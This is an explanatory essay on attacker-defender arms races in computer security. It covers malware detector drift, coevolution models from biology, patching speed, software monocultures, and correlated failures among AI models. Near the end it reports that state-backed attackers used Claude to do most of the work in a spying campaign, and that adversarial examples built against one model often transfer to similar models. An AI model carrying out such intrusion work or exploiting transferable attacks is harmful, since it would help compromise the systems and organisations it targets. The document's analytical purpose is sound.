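Malware detectors hold up much better over months than over years. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) gathered 3.2 million files, mostly Windows programs, over 64 weeks and set aside the last twelve weeks for testing. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that a detector trained on the first 52 weeks caught 94.5 per cent of the malware in the test files while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

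New families are rare over so short a time. Joyce and colleagues counted 75 families that appeared at least ten times in the test files but never in the training files. These families accounted for 2,709 of about 303,000 malicious test files, or roughly 1 per cent, while twelve families made up a third of all the malware. Most of the malware a detector has to classify next month is therefore related to malware in its training data.

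The data also include 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products recognised when someone first submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with all of these products. At least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products recognised each file. The trained detector did substantially worse on these files. These files show the defenders' half of a cycle in which attackers get past everything for a while and antivirus firms then catch up. Their number doesn't show how often this happens, because Joyce and colleagues collected as many of them as they could find but only sampled the other files.

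Malware developers often prepare for detection by submitting early versions of their programs to public detection tools, according to research cited in *Trident* (2026). The usual remedy for drift, *Trident* reports, is to have experts periodically label a selection of new files and retrain the detector on them, which works but is slow and expensive. Experiments in *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the Android study, found that classifiers' performance may remain inconsistent over time even with retraining.

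### Which mode, and is the score steady?

Spam and malware both fit the chase mode best, though neither fits it perfectly. Defences work best against attacks from about their own time, and many abandoned tricks stay abandoned. Filters caught classic spam more and more reliably, which looks like an arms race that the filters won. But spammers kept sending it, presumably because some mailboxes had poor filters or none, and it still made up about a fifth of all spam in 2010.

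Fluctuation is harder to establish. The best sign is the late spam that filter releases from 2002 and 2003 would have partly caught but three later releases would have missed. To test for fluctuation in malware, researchers could run detectors trained on 2014 programs on each later year separately and look for years in which performance recovers. The large variation that Haque and colleagues found is consistent with such recoveries, but it could equally come from changes in which apps they could collect.

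A permanent win for the defence is much easier to rule out, at least for filters and detectors that are not retrained. The Android detectors trained on data from 2013 and 2014 were missing most malware within a few years, whereas a defender who had won permanently would not need to retrain.

It is unknown whether malware succeeds at a steady rate. The security firm Kaspersky counted an average of 500,000 malicious files a day in 2025, 7 per cent more than the year before. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a sign of a growing threat. But the count includes only files that Kaspersky detected, so it could rise because attackers are doing better or because they are failing more often and trying again.

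The research datasets have a related flaw, because Joyce and colleagues, like Haque and colleagues, treat a file as harmless if no antivirus product flags it. Malware that evades every product is therefore labeled harmless. Measuring how well each side is doing would require counting successful infections over many years, and a detector's accuracy on known malware is a poor substitute for that count.

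## Does the side that adapts faster win?

The balance in a contest can stay steady only if neither side falls far behind. The Android detectors trained on programs from 2013 and 2014 are an extreme case because they stopped adapting altogether. When both sides keep adapting but at different speeds, the faster one should be ahead more of the time. Biologists have tested this idea and found that how much speed helps depends on where it comes from.

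### Where speed comes from

A species can evolve quickly because it has short generations, frequent mutations, a large population or strong selection. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) separated these causes in a model in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*. Two populations play matching pennies, with types in place of coin faces. At each step one individual reproduces and one dies. Fitter individuals are more likely to reproduce, and offspring occasionally mutate to the other type. The researchers slowed the first population in one respect at a time and kept everything else equal.

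In the long run, the slower population did worse whatever had slowed it, but over the first 50 generations the cause mattered. Weaker selection and a smaller population hurt it badly, and a generation ten times as long hurt it mildly. A mutation rate ten times lower had no visible effect, because the outcome in so short a time depends mostly on types that already exist.

If mutations are rare, each population is nearly always uniform, and the share of time that the first one spends ahead follows from their equations:

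$$S=\frac{1+\rho r}{(1+\rho)(1+r)}$$

Here $r$ is how often new mutants arise in the first population relative to the second, whether through more mutation or faster reproduction, and $\rho$ is how many times more likely a helpful mutation is to take over a population than a harmful one. When the two sides produce mutants equally fast, $S$ is one half. When selection is strong, $\rho$ is very large and $S$ approaches $r/(1+r)$, so a side that produces mutants twice as fast is ahead two thirds of the time, and one that produces them ten times as fast is ahead 91 per cent of the time. In populations of 50 where a win adds 5 per cent to fitness, $\rho$ is about 11, and the side that is ten times as fast is ahead 84 per cent of the time.

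Even a very fast side regularly loses its lead, partly because the game has two types on each side and every type has a counter. In this model, adapting faster improves a side's steady score but can never secure a lasting win.

The model also leaves out migration, which brings in new variants from other populations. According to *Differential impact of simultaneous migration on coevolving hosts and parasites*, theory predicts that the species that migrates more will be ahead, other things being equal, unless it migrates so much that its populations become alike. Short generations are a less reliable advantage. If a parasite has little genetic variation, shorter generations strengthen selection and can leave it less able to keep up with a changing host.

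### Are parasites ahead of their hosts?

Many parasites reproduce much faster than their hosts, so one might expect them to be ahead almost everywhere. Biologists check this by collecting hosts and parasites from several places and testing each parasite on local hosts and on hosts from the other places. A parasite that does better on local hosts is *locally adapted*. The test is similar to a time-shift test, but it compares places instead of times. In *Habitat Heterogeneity, Host Population Structure, and Parasite Local Adaptation*, Lively (2017) describes local adaptation as common but the results as somewhat mixed.

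In *A synthesis of experimental work on parasite local adaptation*, Greischar and Koskella (2007) pooled experiments on 57 pairings of host and parasite from 54 studies. They found local adaptation significantly more often where the parasite migrated more than its host. Generation time and the harm the parasite did made no difference, as Poulin and Forbes (2011) report in *Meta-analysis and research on host–parasite interactions*. Hoeksema and Forde (2007), in *The role of biology and biologists*, also found that differences in dispersal explained how well parasites infected local hosts, while relative generation times did not. Their published analysis reports that, in experiments that tested every population both at home and away, parasites had a significant home advantage only where their genes moved between populations more than their hosts' genes did.

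This is surprising if speed means generations per year. It suggests that parasites are limited more by their supply of new variants than by the number of generations in which to select them. But the two teams presumably drew on many of the same experiments, so the second analysis does not independently confirm the first. Also, when Hoeksema and Forde added the experiments with incomplete designs, no species trait explained the results.

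Lively's model gives another reason why a fast parasite may show no lead. Suppose that there are $H$ types of host and as many types of parasite, and that each parasite can infect only the matching host. If $p_i$ and $h_i$ are the shares of type $i$ among parasites and hosts, the chance that a parasite infects a host it meets is

$$\sum_i p_i h_i=\frac1H+H\,\mathrm{cov}(p_i,h_i)$$

The covariance is positive when the common parasites match the common hosts. If all host types are equally common, the covariance is zero, and the parasite cannot do better than chance however fast it evolves.

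Lively simulated 20 host populations with nine host types each and varied how much infection harmed them. At every level of harm, parasites infected about one in nine hosts from elsewhere. Mild parasites infected a much larger share of local hosts, because the host type best suited to each place took over and the parasites evolved to infect it. At intermediate levels of harm, the parasites held back whichever type was common, so the hosts stayed diverse and the parasites' home advantage almost vanished. These parasites affected their hosts' evolution more than the mild ones did, yet they were not ahead by the usual test, which compares infection rates in local and foreign hosts.

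### Unequal stakes

A fox chasing a rabbit risks only a meal, while the rabbit risks its life. Richard Dawkins and John Krebs called this the *life-dinner principle*. The stronger selection on rabbits should make them evolve faster than foxes and tend to stay ahead. Veller and colleagues' results fit this, since strong selection was among the factors that most sped up evolution in both the short and the long run. Brockhurst and colleagues note an exception for prey with physical or chemical defences that endanger their predators. A garter snake that eats a toxic newt risks its own life, so the two sides are more evenly matched.

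In security the principle often works against the defender. A criminal who lives off break-ins has to get past the current defences or find other work, whereas for most of the firms he attacks, security is one expense among many. The pressure to adapt works through budgets and attention rather than deaths, and a firm can raise its effort quickly after a bad loss, so the advantage is less fixed than it is between foxes and rabbits.

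### When the slower side gains

Slowness can be an advantage when two species benefit from each other. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found that the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share of the benefit. They named this the Red King effect. In the game they studied, shown below, each population can insist on the larger share or give way. The first number in each cell is the first population's payoff.

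| | Population 2 gives way | Population 2 insists |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 insists | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Population 1 gives way | $k$, $k$ | 1, 2 |

If $k$ is 1.5, members of either population do better by giving way whenever more than a third of the other population insists. If both populations start with more than a third insisting, giving way spreads in both. The faster one soon has fewer than a third of its members insisting. From then on, insisting does better in the slower population, which ends up with the larger share. Bergstrom and Lachmann write that slow evolution "effectively ties the hands of a species", which lets it commit to a threat.

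The result depends on the payoffs. When $k$ is 1.5, four ninths of all possible starting points put the populations in the state just described. In another ninth, both start with fewer than a third insisting, and the faster side gains by being first to insist. In the remaining four ninths, speed does not affect which side gets the larger share. When $k$ is 0.5, the threshold rises from a third to 60 per cent. The first of these fractions then falls to 16 per cent and the second rises to 36 per cent, so the faster side usually gains.

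Veller and colleagues found that the effect reverses again over very long periods, as rare mutations tip the populations from one arrangement to the other. With a small $k$, the population under weaker selection then does better, and mutation rate and generation time do not matter. In large populations under strong selection, the reversal takes so long that the first result is the relevant one. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, add that rewards for cooperating, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can also switch the advantage from one side to the other. The Red King effect is therefore possible in mutualism, but it does not always occur.

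The advantage of adapting slowly doesn't carry over to enemies, because a commitment is useful only if the other side would rather give in than have no agreement. A host that fails to change its defenses makes no threat that matters to the parasite. Ransom is a partial exception. Once an attacker has encrypted a firm's files, both may prefer a payment to none, and a firm whose rules forbid paying may bargain better than one that decides case by case. But this affects only the size of the ransom, and the firm's slowness did nothing to keep the attacker out.

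### A simple model of exposure

Between attackers and defenders, then, speed should help. Suppose that attackers find a new working attack every $A$ days and that defenders need $D$ days to answer each one. The share of time during which the defenders are exposed is

$$E=\min\left(\frac DA,\,1\right)$$

If a new attack appears every 30 days ($A$ = 30) and the defenders take 7 days to answer it ($D$ = 7), they are exposed 23 per cent of the time. If both sides become ten times as fast, a new attack appears every 3 days, the answer takes 0.7 days, and the defenders are still exposed 23 per cent of the time. If only the attackers become ten times as fast, each new attack arrives before the defenders have answered the last one, so they are always exposed. Cutting the response from 7 days to 4 would not reduce their exposure, because a new attack would still arrive every 3 days.

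The threshold is so sharp because the model spaces the attacks evenly. If they arrive at random with the same average interval, the defenders are safe at a given moment only if no attack has arrived in the past $D$ days, and the exposure becomes

$$E=1-e^{-D/A}$$

The figures change to 21 per cent at the original speeds and 90 per cent when only the attackers speed up. Further improvement now always helps. In both versions only the ratio of the two speeds matters, which is the Red Queen hypothesis in its simplest form.

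The ratio of the two sides' speeds is not enough to predict the outcome if part of an attack takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose an attacker needs two days inside a network to find and copy anything valuable. At the original speeds, a gap is open for seven days in every 30, which leaves her five useful days, or 17 per cent of the time. If both sides speed up tenfold but the theft still takes two days, the defenders close each gap after 0.7 days and she gets nothing. Equal speedups can therefore favour the defenders, at least until attackers speed up the theft as well.

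The model leaves out a good deal more:

- Defenders do not all respond at the same speed, and attackers can look for the slow ones.
- An attacker may hide an attack for months, so that $D$ includes the time that it takes anyone to notice.
- Defenders may find a flaw first and fix it before anyone uses it, which lengthens $A$.
- Flaws may become harder to find as defenders fix them, a possibility that a later section discusses.
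- Exposure is not damage, because a day's exposure may cost a hospital far more than it costs a shop.

### Patches, new code and roadside bombs

For a single known flaw, attackers race to exploit it before defenders install the patch. A 2024 analysis of time-to-exploit trends by the security firm Mandiant put the average time from patch to exploitation at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and five days for 2023. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took around 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited. At that pace, a typical organisation would have finished patching shortly before the average attack began in 2018 and 2019, but about 50 days after it began in 2023.

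That comparison is rough. The two firms counted different flaws, an average hides wide variation, and part of the fall may come from investigators noticing early attacks that they used to miss. Both figures also cover only exploited flaws, and attackers never use most published flaws. Still, the gap is wide enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it. Some organisations take weeks to patch because a patch can break the software that their business runs on.

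Defenders can also gain by changing their software before any attack. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examines when people found flaws in successive releases of widely used programs. The first flaw in a new release usually took longer to find than the second. The paper calls this initial quiet period the *honeymoon* and attributes it more to attackers' unfamiliarity with the new code than to the code's quality. In the exposure model, $A$ starts high after a release and falls as attackers learn. Releasing more often should then restart the learning, but new releases contain much old code, and the paper found that reused code contributes heavily to the flaws discovered later.

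Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) applied the Red Queen to armed conflict in *Pattern in Escalations in Insurgent and Terrorist Activity*. They looked at the intervals between days on which insurgents killed coalition soldiers in provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq, and fitted the curve

$$\tau_n=\tau_1 n^{-b}$$

where $\tau_1$ is the first interval, $\tau_n$ is the $n$th, and $b$ describes how quickly the attacks speed up. If $\tau_1$ is 100 days and $b$ is 0.5, the hundredth interval is 10 days. In their account the insurgents are the Red Queen and the coalition is a "Blue King" that tries to keep up with her. When the two adapt equally well, $b$ is zero and the intervals stay the same. When the insurgents adapt faster, $b$ is positive.

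This work measures the score directly, by fatal attacks, which the malware datasets don't allow. But factory workers also speed up along this kind of curve as they gain practice, with nobody opposing them, so a positive $b$ could mean that the insurgents were out-adapting the coalition, or only that they were learning or recruiting. To tell these apart, a researcher would need records of what each side changed and when.

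### What AI does to both clocks

AI can shorten both $A$ and $D$, because a system that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for a software maker. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the defensive use in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Systems built by seven teams searched, without human help, real open-source software into which the organisers had inserted flaws. They found 54 of the inserted flaws and patched 43 of those. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not inserted.

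Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude AI in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The company estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the attempted break-ins succeeded. This is one firm's account of the misuse of its own product, and it doesn't establish how much sooner the attackers succeeded than they would have by hand.

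Neither case measures the whole of $D$. Suppose that defenders take three of the seven days to notice an attack and write a fix, and four to test and install it. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast and doesn't change the second, the response still takes 4.3 days. If AI also makes attackers ten times as fast, a new attack arrives every three days, and the defenders' exposure rises from 23 per cent to 100 per cent, although AI sped up the attackers and the first part of the response equally. Automatic updates, whose risks Somayaji pointed out, can shorten the second part.

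Li and Liao (2025), in *Does AI Benefit Cyberattackers More?*, simulated a longer contest over ransomware, in which both sides have AI that improves as they play. One attacker faces many targets. The chance that an attack on a target succeeds is

$$\gamma=1-e^{-A_a/A_n}$$

where $A_a$ and $A_n$ are the AI levels of the attacker and the target. Like the exposure, it depends only on a ratio. Equal levels give a success rate of 63 per cent, whether both are low or both are high. An attacker with twice the target's level succeeds 86 per cent of the time, and one with half of it 39 per cent. Each side's improvement slows over time, but the other side's progress partly offsets the slowing.

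The attacker more often ended with the higher level, and her wealth kept growing. Li and Liao think this is probably because she learns from every target, while each target learns only from its own encounters with her. This closely resembles migration in parasites, since in both cases the side with more sources of useful variation is ahead, even if neither side is inherently quicker. The assumption that targets learn separately is also the weakest part of the model, because real defenders pool what they learn, as antivirus firms do for their customers. A version in which targets shared their experience might well give a different result. In the simulation, neither side pays for AI after the start, and no field data support the model.

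### When order and cost matter more

The side that adapts faster wins when every attack has an answer, every answer leaves room for another attack, and both sides can deploy changes soon after making them. Patching and spam filtering come close to meeting these conditions. In other contests, one side has the advantage because it sees the other's move before making its own. In matching pennies, for example, a player who sees the opponent's coin before choosing can win every round, even if the opponent chooses faster.

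Moni and colleagues point out that an attacker who tests malware on an antivirus product learns within seconds whether the product will detect it, and may then have minutes, days or years to use it. They consider slowing her down by delaying the product's reports. A product that reported detections only once a month would make her wait up to a month for each result, but it would also let malware run on customers' machines for just as long.

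In the exposure model, whether such a delay helps depends on how many tests the attacker must run in sequence. Adding 30 days to the defenders' response raises $D$ from 7 to 37. If the attacker needs a single test, $A$ rises from 30 to 60 and the exposure rises from 23 to 62 per cent. If she has to run five tests one after another, $A$ becomes 180 and the exposure falls to 21 per cent. She could avoid most of the wait by running her tests side by side on several machines, so a plain delay looks like a poor choice. Moni and colleagues also suggest running full scans at random times that neither the user nor an attacker can predict. This protects better than a delay because it removes the attacker's certainty without leaving every customer undefended for a month.

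Randomising also makes the attacker's speed less useful, because reacting quickly doesn't help against a coin toss or nine equally common host types. A slow defender can therefore hold a steady score against a fast attacker by being unpredictable, as long as no single attack works against all her choices.

Cost can end a contest that speed alone would prolong. In Li and Liao's game, the attacker works out her expected profit from each target as

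$$\pi=\gamma\,pR-C$$

where $p$ is the chance that the target pays, $R$ is the ransom and $C$ is the cost of the attack. She ignores any target on which she expects a loss. Suppose that $R$ is \$100,000, that half of the victims pay and that an attack costs \$20,000. She then needs to succeed more than 40 per cent of the time. A target with twice her AI level keeps her at 39 per cent, so she leaves it alone, even though the target would still lose two attacks in five. If AI cuts the cost of an attack to \$2,000, she needs to succeed only 4 per cent of the time, and the target would need about 25 times her level to put her off. Cheaper attacks can therefore undo a defender's lead without the attacker becoming any better at getting in.

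## Why is a uniform population easier to attack?

An attack costs less per victim if it works on many victims. Suppose a criminal spends \$20,000 working out how to break into a firm. If no other firm uses the same design, she has to recover the whole sum from one ransom, but if a hundred firms use it, the work costs her \$200 per firm. A *monoculture* is a population whose members share the same design and so the same weaknesses. The word comes from farming, where uniformity is even more dangerous because a disease can also spread from one plant to the next.

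### How mixing types stops an epidemic

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its *reproduction number*, $R$, the average number of others that one case infects while nearly everyone is still healthy. If $R$ is 3, one case leads to 3, then 9, then 27, until the disease begins to run out of healthy hosts. In the standard model, the share $z$ of the population that eventually catches it satisfies

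$$z=1-e^{-Rz}$$

which gives 94 per cent when $R$ is 3.

Suppose the hosts are divided equally among four types, well mixed, and the pathogen can infect only one type. Each case meets as many hosts as it would in a uniform population, but only a quarter of them can catch the disease, so it infects 0.75 others on average instead of 3. The outbreak shrinks at every step and ends after about four cases ($1+0.75+0.56+\dots$). Even if four strains arrive, one for each type, each strain dies out separately.

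If a type makes up a share $h$ of the population, the strain that matches it spreads only if $Rh$ is more than 1. With an $R$ of 3, a type is safe as long as it makes up less than a third of the population. Two equal types are too few, because each case still infects 1.5 others and the strain eventually reaches 58 per cent of the type it matches, or 29 per cent of all hosts. When $R$ is higher, rarer types are also at risk. A computer worm that could reach 50 other machines before anyone cleaned up the first one would spread through any program that ran on more than 2 per cent of machines.

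This protection depends on mixing. If a farmer plants the four types in four separate fields, each field is a monoculture with an $R$ of 3. It also depends on the pathogen being a specialist. A strain that could infect all four types would spread unless that ability reduced its $R$ by more than two thirds.

### Same average loss, fewer disasters

Many attacks do not spread from victim to victim. An attacker who finds a flaw in a program may use it directly against every firm that runs the program. In such cases, software diversity may not reduce the average loss, but it makes it much less likely that every firm will be hit at once.

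Suppose that each year attackers have a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw in any given design and breaking into every firm that uses it. The table compares 100 firms that all use one design with 100 firms split evenly among four designs. In the last column, the four designs share a component that accounts for about half of each design's risk.

| | One design | Four unrelated designs | Four designs with a shared component |
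|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms hit per year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that some firm is hit | 10% | 34% | 23% |
| Chance that all are hit | 10% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Average damage if it grows with the square of the number hit (one design = 100) | 100 | 33 | 64 |

With four unrelated designs, break-ins happen more than three times as often as with a single design, but each usually affects only a quarter of the firms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how losses add up. An insurer with plenty of money may not care, but a city would much rather have one hospital in four offline every few years than all of them at once, because the others can take its patients. If the designs share a component, most of the protection against a total loss is gone, even though the designs look different to their users.

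### Evidence from fields and ponds

The American maize crop of 1970 had this kind of shared component. Seed companies sold many varieties, but about 85 per cent of the country's maize carried the same inherited trait, called Texas cytoplasm. Plants with this trait produced no fertile pollen, so the companies did not have to remove the tassels by hand. A new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight was especially damaging to these plants. It destroyed about 15 per cent of the national crop, and the seed companies went back to ordinary maize.

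*Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?* (Gibson and Nguyen, 2020) pools 102 studies of 81 combinations of host and parasite to estimate how much diversity helps in general. In experiments on crops, disease was about 50 per cent lower in mixtures than in monocultures, or about 40 per cent lower if each study counts once, however many experiments it contains. In experiments on other hosts, mostly invertebrates, diversity reduced parasitism by about 20 per cent.

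In the best-known crop experiment, Zhu and colleagues (2000) had Chinese farmers plant different varieties of rice side by side. According to Gibson and Nguyen, the mixture roughly doubled the yield of a desirable variety, and the farmers no longer needed fungicide against rice blast, a fungal disease. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* suggests a reason. The varieties came from two rice subspecies with different immune defences, and fungus that specialises on one subspecies probably does less harm to the other.

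Gains of this size are unusual. Across a range of crops, mixtures yield only 2 to 4 per cent more than monocultures on average, although the gain is larger where disease is common. An earlier analysis of 11 studies of stem rust in wheat found that mixtures reduced the disease by 28 per cent on average, but some mixtures had more rust than the monocultures. A farmer who expects little disease therefore has only a weak reason to mix varieties, especially since they may ripen or cook differently.

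Japanese breeders developed several lines of Koshihikari, a prized rice variety, that are almost identical except in how they resist blast, a fungal disease. Farmers planted a mixture of these lines on 94,000 hectares in 2005, which varied the crop's resistance while keeping the harvest uniform. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) describes how growers monitor which strains of the fungus are present and adjust the seed mixture in response. Diversity did not end the contest, because growers still have to respond when the fungus changes.

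The evidence from natural populations is less clear. Across 22 field studies, Gibson and Nguyen found practically no correlation between a host population's genetic diversity and how heavily it was parasitised ($r=-0.03$). They suggest that diversity can reduce parasitism, but that parasites can also increase diversity by favouring rare host types, so a heavily parasitised population may also be diverse. Populations of threatened species did show the expected pattern, with fewer parasites where diversity was higher ($r=-0.54$).

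Ekroth and colleagues (2019) also found a moderate benefit in 23 studies of hosts other than crops. Paplauskas (2026) combined the non-plant data from both analyses in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, so his study largely re-examines the same experiments. He found that the benefit was statistically significant only for parasites that infect a single host species. This fits the epidemic example, since a generalist does not lose chances to spread by reaching the wrong type of host.

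Paplauskas also tested whether diversity makes outbreaks less variable. Over all 211 comparisons it had no effect. For specialist parasites, the effect seemed to depend on the parasites' own diversity. Diverse hosts tended to have more predictable outbreaks when the parasites were uniform and less predictable ones when the parasites were diverse. Neither tendency was significant alone, but the difference between them was ($P=0.03$). This would be expected if a uniform host population is either entirely susceptible or entirely immune to a single strain, but many strains nearly always include one that can infect it. The evidence is thin because almost all the uniform parasites came from laboratory studies and most of the diverse ones from the field.

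### The argument over Microsoft

Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) applied the idea to software in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*. They observed that diversity makes living systems robust and that computers notably lack it. They proposed randomising each copy of a program in ways that do not affect what it does, instead of asking people to write different programs.

Forrest and colleagues used the *buffer overflow* as their test case. In this attack, the attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside room for. The excess spills into neighbouring memory and can overwrite the address that determines which instruction the computer runs next. The attacker has to know how far away that address is, and the distance is normally the same in every copy of the program. The researchers made each copy set aside a random amount of extra memory, which defeated a simple attack of this kind.

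The argument became public in 2003, when Dan Geer and other security experts published *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*. They wrote that Microsoft's near-monopoly magnified security risks and that society had to depend less on a single operating system. Three years later, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* called the report prescient in many ways because Microsoft had become a huge target, but firms had mostly decided that running several systems would cost too much.

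A common product suffers more from malware, an effect Freedom to Tinker (2004) calls the "monoculture penalty". It is a more attractive target, and an infection spreads faster because more of the machines it tries are vulnerable. The reproduction number reflects only the faster spread. Because a rare product is a less attractive target, it may be safer even if it is badly written.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later found flaws in its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he points out that two computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, antivirus software, patches and settings. The Storm worm reached at most about 1 per cent of its possible victims, between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion. Farmers can spray a uniform crop, but they cannot protect it so easily.

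Schneier also argues that people underrate the cost of diversity. A firm that ran half its machines on Windows and half on Linux would need experts in both, and one system locked down by experts is much safer than two set up by less skilled staff. He also thinks two systems would add little diversity. South American farmers grew hundreds of varieties of potato, and "two is little better than one". The epidemic example partly contradicts him, since having two types cuts the share eventually infected from 94 to 29 per cent when $R$ is 3. But he is right about fast worms, because half of all machines is far above any safe share for a single program.

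### Three kinds of attack

The US Air Force was planning to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers, and in 2007 a workshop considered whether this was wise. The workshop's report, by Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University, concludes that the answer depends on how attackers get in. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, summarises the trade-offs:

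- *Configuration attacks* exploit mistakes that an administrator or user made in setting up a machine. A monoculture helps here, because experts can work out one safe configuration for everyone. With a thousand different machines, somebody will have set up at least one of them badly.
- *Technology attacks* exploit errors that programmers made in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, because every machine has the same errors.
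- *Trust attacks* use one compromised machine to reach others that trust it. Diversity makes these worse. Different machines have different flaws, and the attacker needs a flaw in only one of them.

The table of 100 firms illustrates the third case if we treat the firms as machines on one network, where breaking into any machine gives access to all. Using four designs instead of one then raises the yearly chance of losing the whole network from 10 to 34 per cent.

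The workshop recommended that the Air Force go ahead with a single system, but one that randomises its memory layout, as Windows Vista did, and that it reduce how much the machines trust each other. Birman and Schneider (2009) repeat the argument in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* and call a monoculture with automatic diversity "a very sensible defense". They reasoned that attackers probably relied on configuration mistakes because these were easy to exploit. Once a standard configuration had removed the mistakes, attackers would move on to technology attacks, so the Air Force needed a defence against those in advance. But the workshop participants had no data on how common each kind of attack was, and could only suppose that the National Security Agency did.

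Randomising the memory layout of each copy of a program is an easy way to add diversity. Suppose the memory can be laid out in 256 ways and an attack works on only one of them. Each attempt then succeeds one time in 256, and a worm that would have reached 50 machines reaches 0.2 on average. The other attempts usually crash the program, so the defender suffers an outage instead of a break-in, which may be no better for a system that has to stay on during a battle. A crash can also leave a record that reveals the layout to an attacker. Randomising cannot fix a flaw in a shared standard, such as the rules by which web pages run programs, because every program that follows the standard has the flaw.

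*N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, describes a different design that doesn't need secrets. It runs several variants of a program side by side, gives them all the same input, and watches for any difference in behaviour. The variants are built so that no attack of a given kind can work on all of them, even if the attacker knows exactly how they differ. For example, if one variant uses only even-numbered addresses and another only odd-numbered ones, no single address that an attacker sends can be valid in both. With ordinary diversity, one successful attack still harms some of the machines, but here the attacker has to defeat every variant at once to avoid being noticed.

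Coffman and Gearhart (2019) caution in the *Johns Hopkins APL Technical Digest* that software diversity is no panacea, because nobody can reliably measure its effect. Biologists can count infected plants in two fields, but a firm that goes a year without a break-in cannot tell whether diversity was the reason.

### When the defence is the monoculture

Defenders who use the same protection are exposed to the same faults in it. On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its program that watches for intruders on the computers of large organisations. Falcon tried to read data that was not there, which crashed both the program and Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

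No attacker was involved, but the mechanism was the same as in an attack on a technological monoculture. Running Windows was not enough to make a machine fail, since less than 1 per cent of Windows machines were affected. Those machines were concentrated in organisations that many people rely on, so a population can be dangerously uniform in one component even if that component's overall share is small. Falcon also had deep access to the system, which it needed to detect intruders.

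The outage also shows why security products are hard to diversify. CrowdStrike could protect its customers quickly because they all ran the same program, and a slow, staged release would have left some of them exposed to new attacks for longer. In the exposure model, a uniform population shortens the response time $D$ but makes each mistake affect everyone. Releasing an update to a small share of machines first, and to the rest a few hours later, delays protection only slightly and would have limited the damage in this case.

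### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

The table's middle column assumes that the four designs fail independently, which engineers have known since the 1980s is hard to achieve. In *N-version programming*, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, at least two fail on about three inputs in a million, so voting makes the system more than 300 times as reliable. But if just a tenth of each version's failures occur on inputs where all three fail, the system fails on about one input in 10,000, only a tenfold improvement.

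Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions, and each was run on a million tests. The versions were individually very reliable (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, 1990), but more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than independence predicts. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99 per cent confidence, though only for the problem they had set.

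A likely explanation is that some inputs are difficult for everybody. Programmers who have never spoken to each other tend to overlook the same special case, much as students make the same error in an exam. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* considers software that lives depend on, which may need to fail less than once in a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. No experiment can run long enough to show that versions fail independently at that level, so anyone who claims they do is relying on faith.

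The method was also always expensive, since writing $N$ versions costs about $N$ times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) explains that the method therefore survived mainly in safety-critical systems. Now that language models can write programs cheaply, people have started experimenting with it again.

The results with AI models so far repeat those of the 1980s. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses AI models that write, defend and test the same software, cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models, 224 problems and five programming languages. Different models failed on the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. A majority vote among five of them gave less than half the improvement that independent versions would have given.

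### Why AI models share weaknesses

Most AI products are built on a small number of *base models*, which a few companies train on enormous amounts of text and other firms then adapt. If two firms adapt the same base model, an input that confuses one product may well confuse the other. But models from different companies also have much in common. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) lists overlapping training data, nearly identical designs and shared methods of further training. Companies also use *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's answers, and the paper warns that the smaller model may inherit the larger one's weaknesses too. The number of available models therefore does not prove that they are diverse, just as the number of maize varieties did not in 1970.

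The usual tests do not detect this problem because they score each model separately. Two models that each withstand 95 per cent of a set of attacks get the same score whether they fail on the same 5 per cent or on entirely different attacks. If they fail on the same ones, an attacker can use any attack from the set that defeats one model to defeat the other.

Researchers had already shown that attacks can carry over from one model to another. *Adversarial examples* are inputs with small changes, often too small for a person to notice, that cause a model to make a mistake. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the more alike two models are built, the more often examples developed against one also work on the other, and in some cases they work every time. An attacker can therefore practise on a model she controls and then attack one she has never seen. Malware authors do the same when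 they test against a copy of the victim's antivirus program.

### Where the idea of algorithmic monoculture came from

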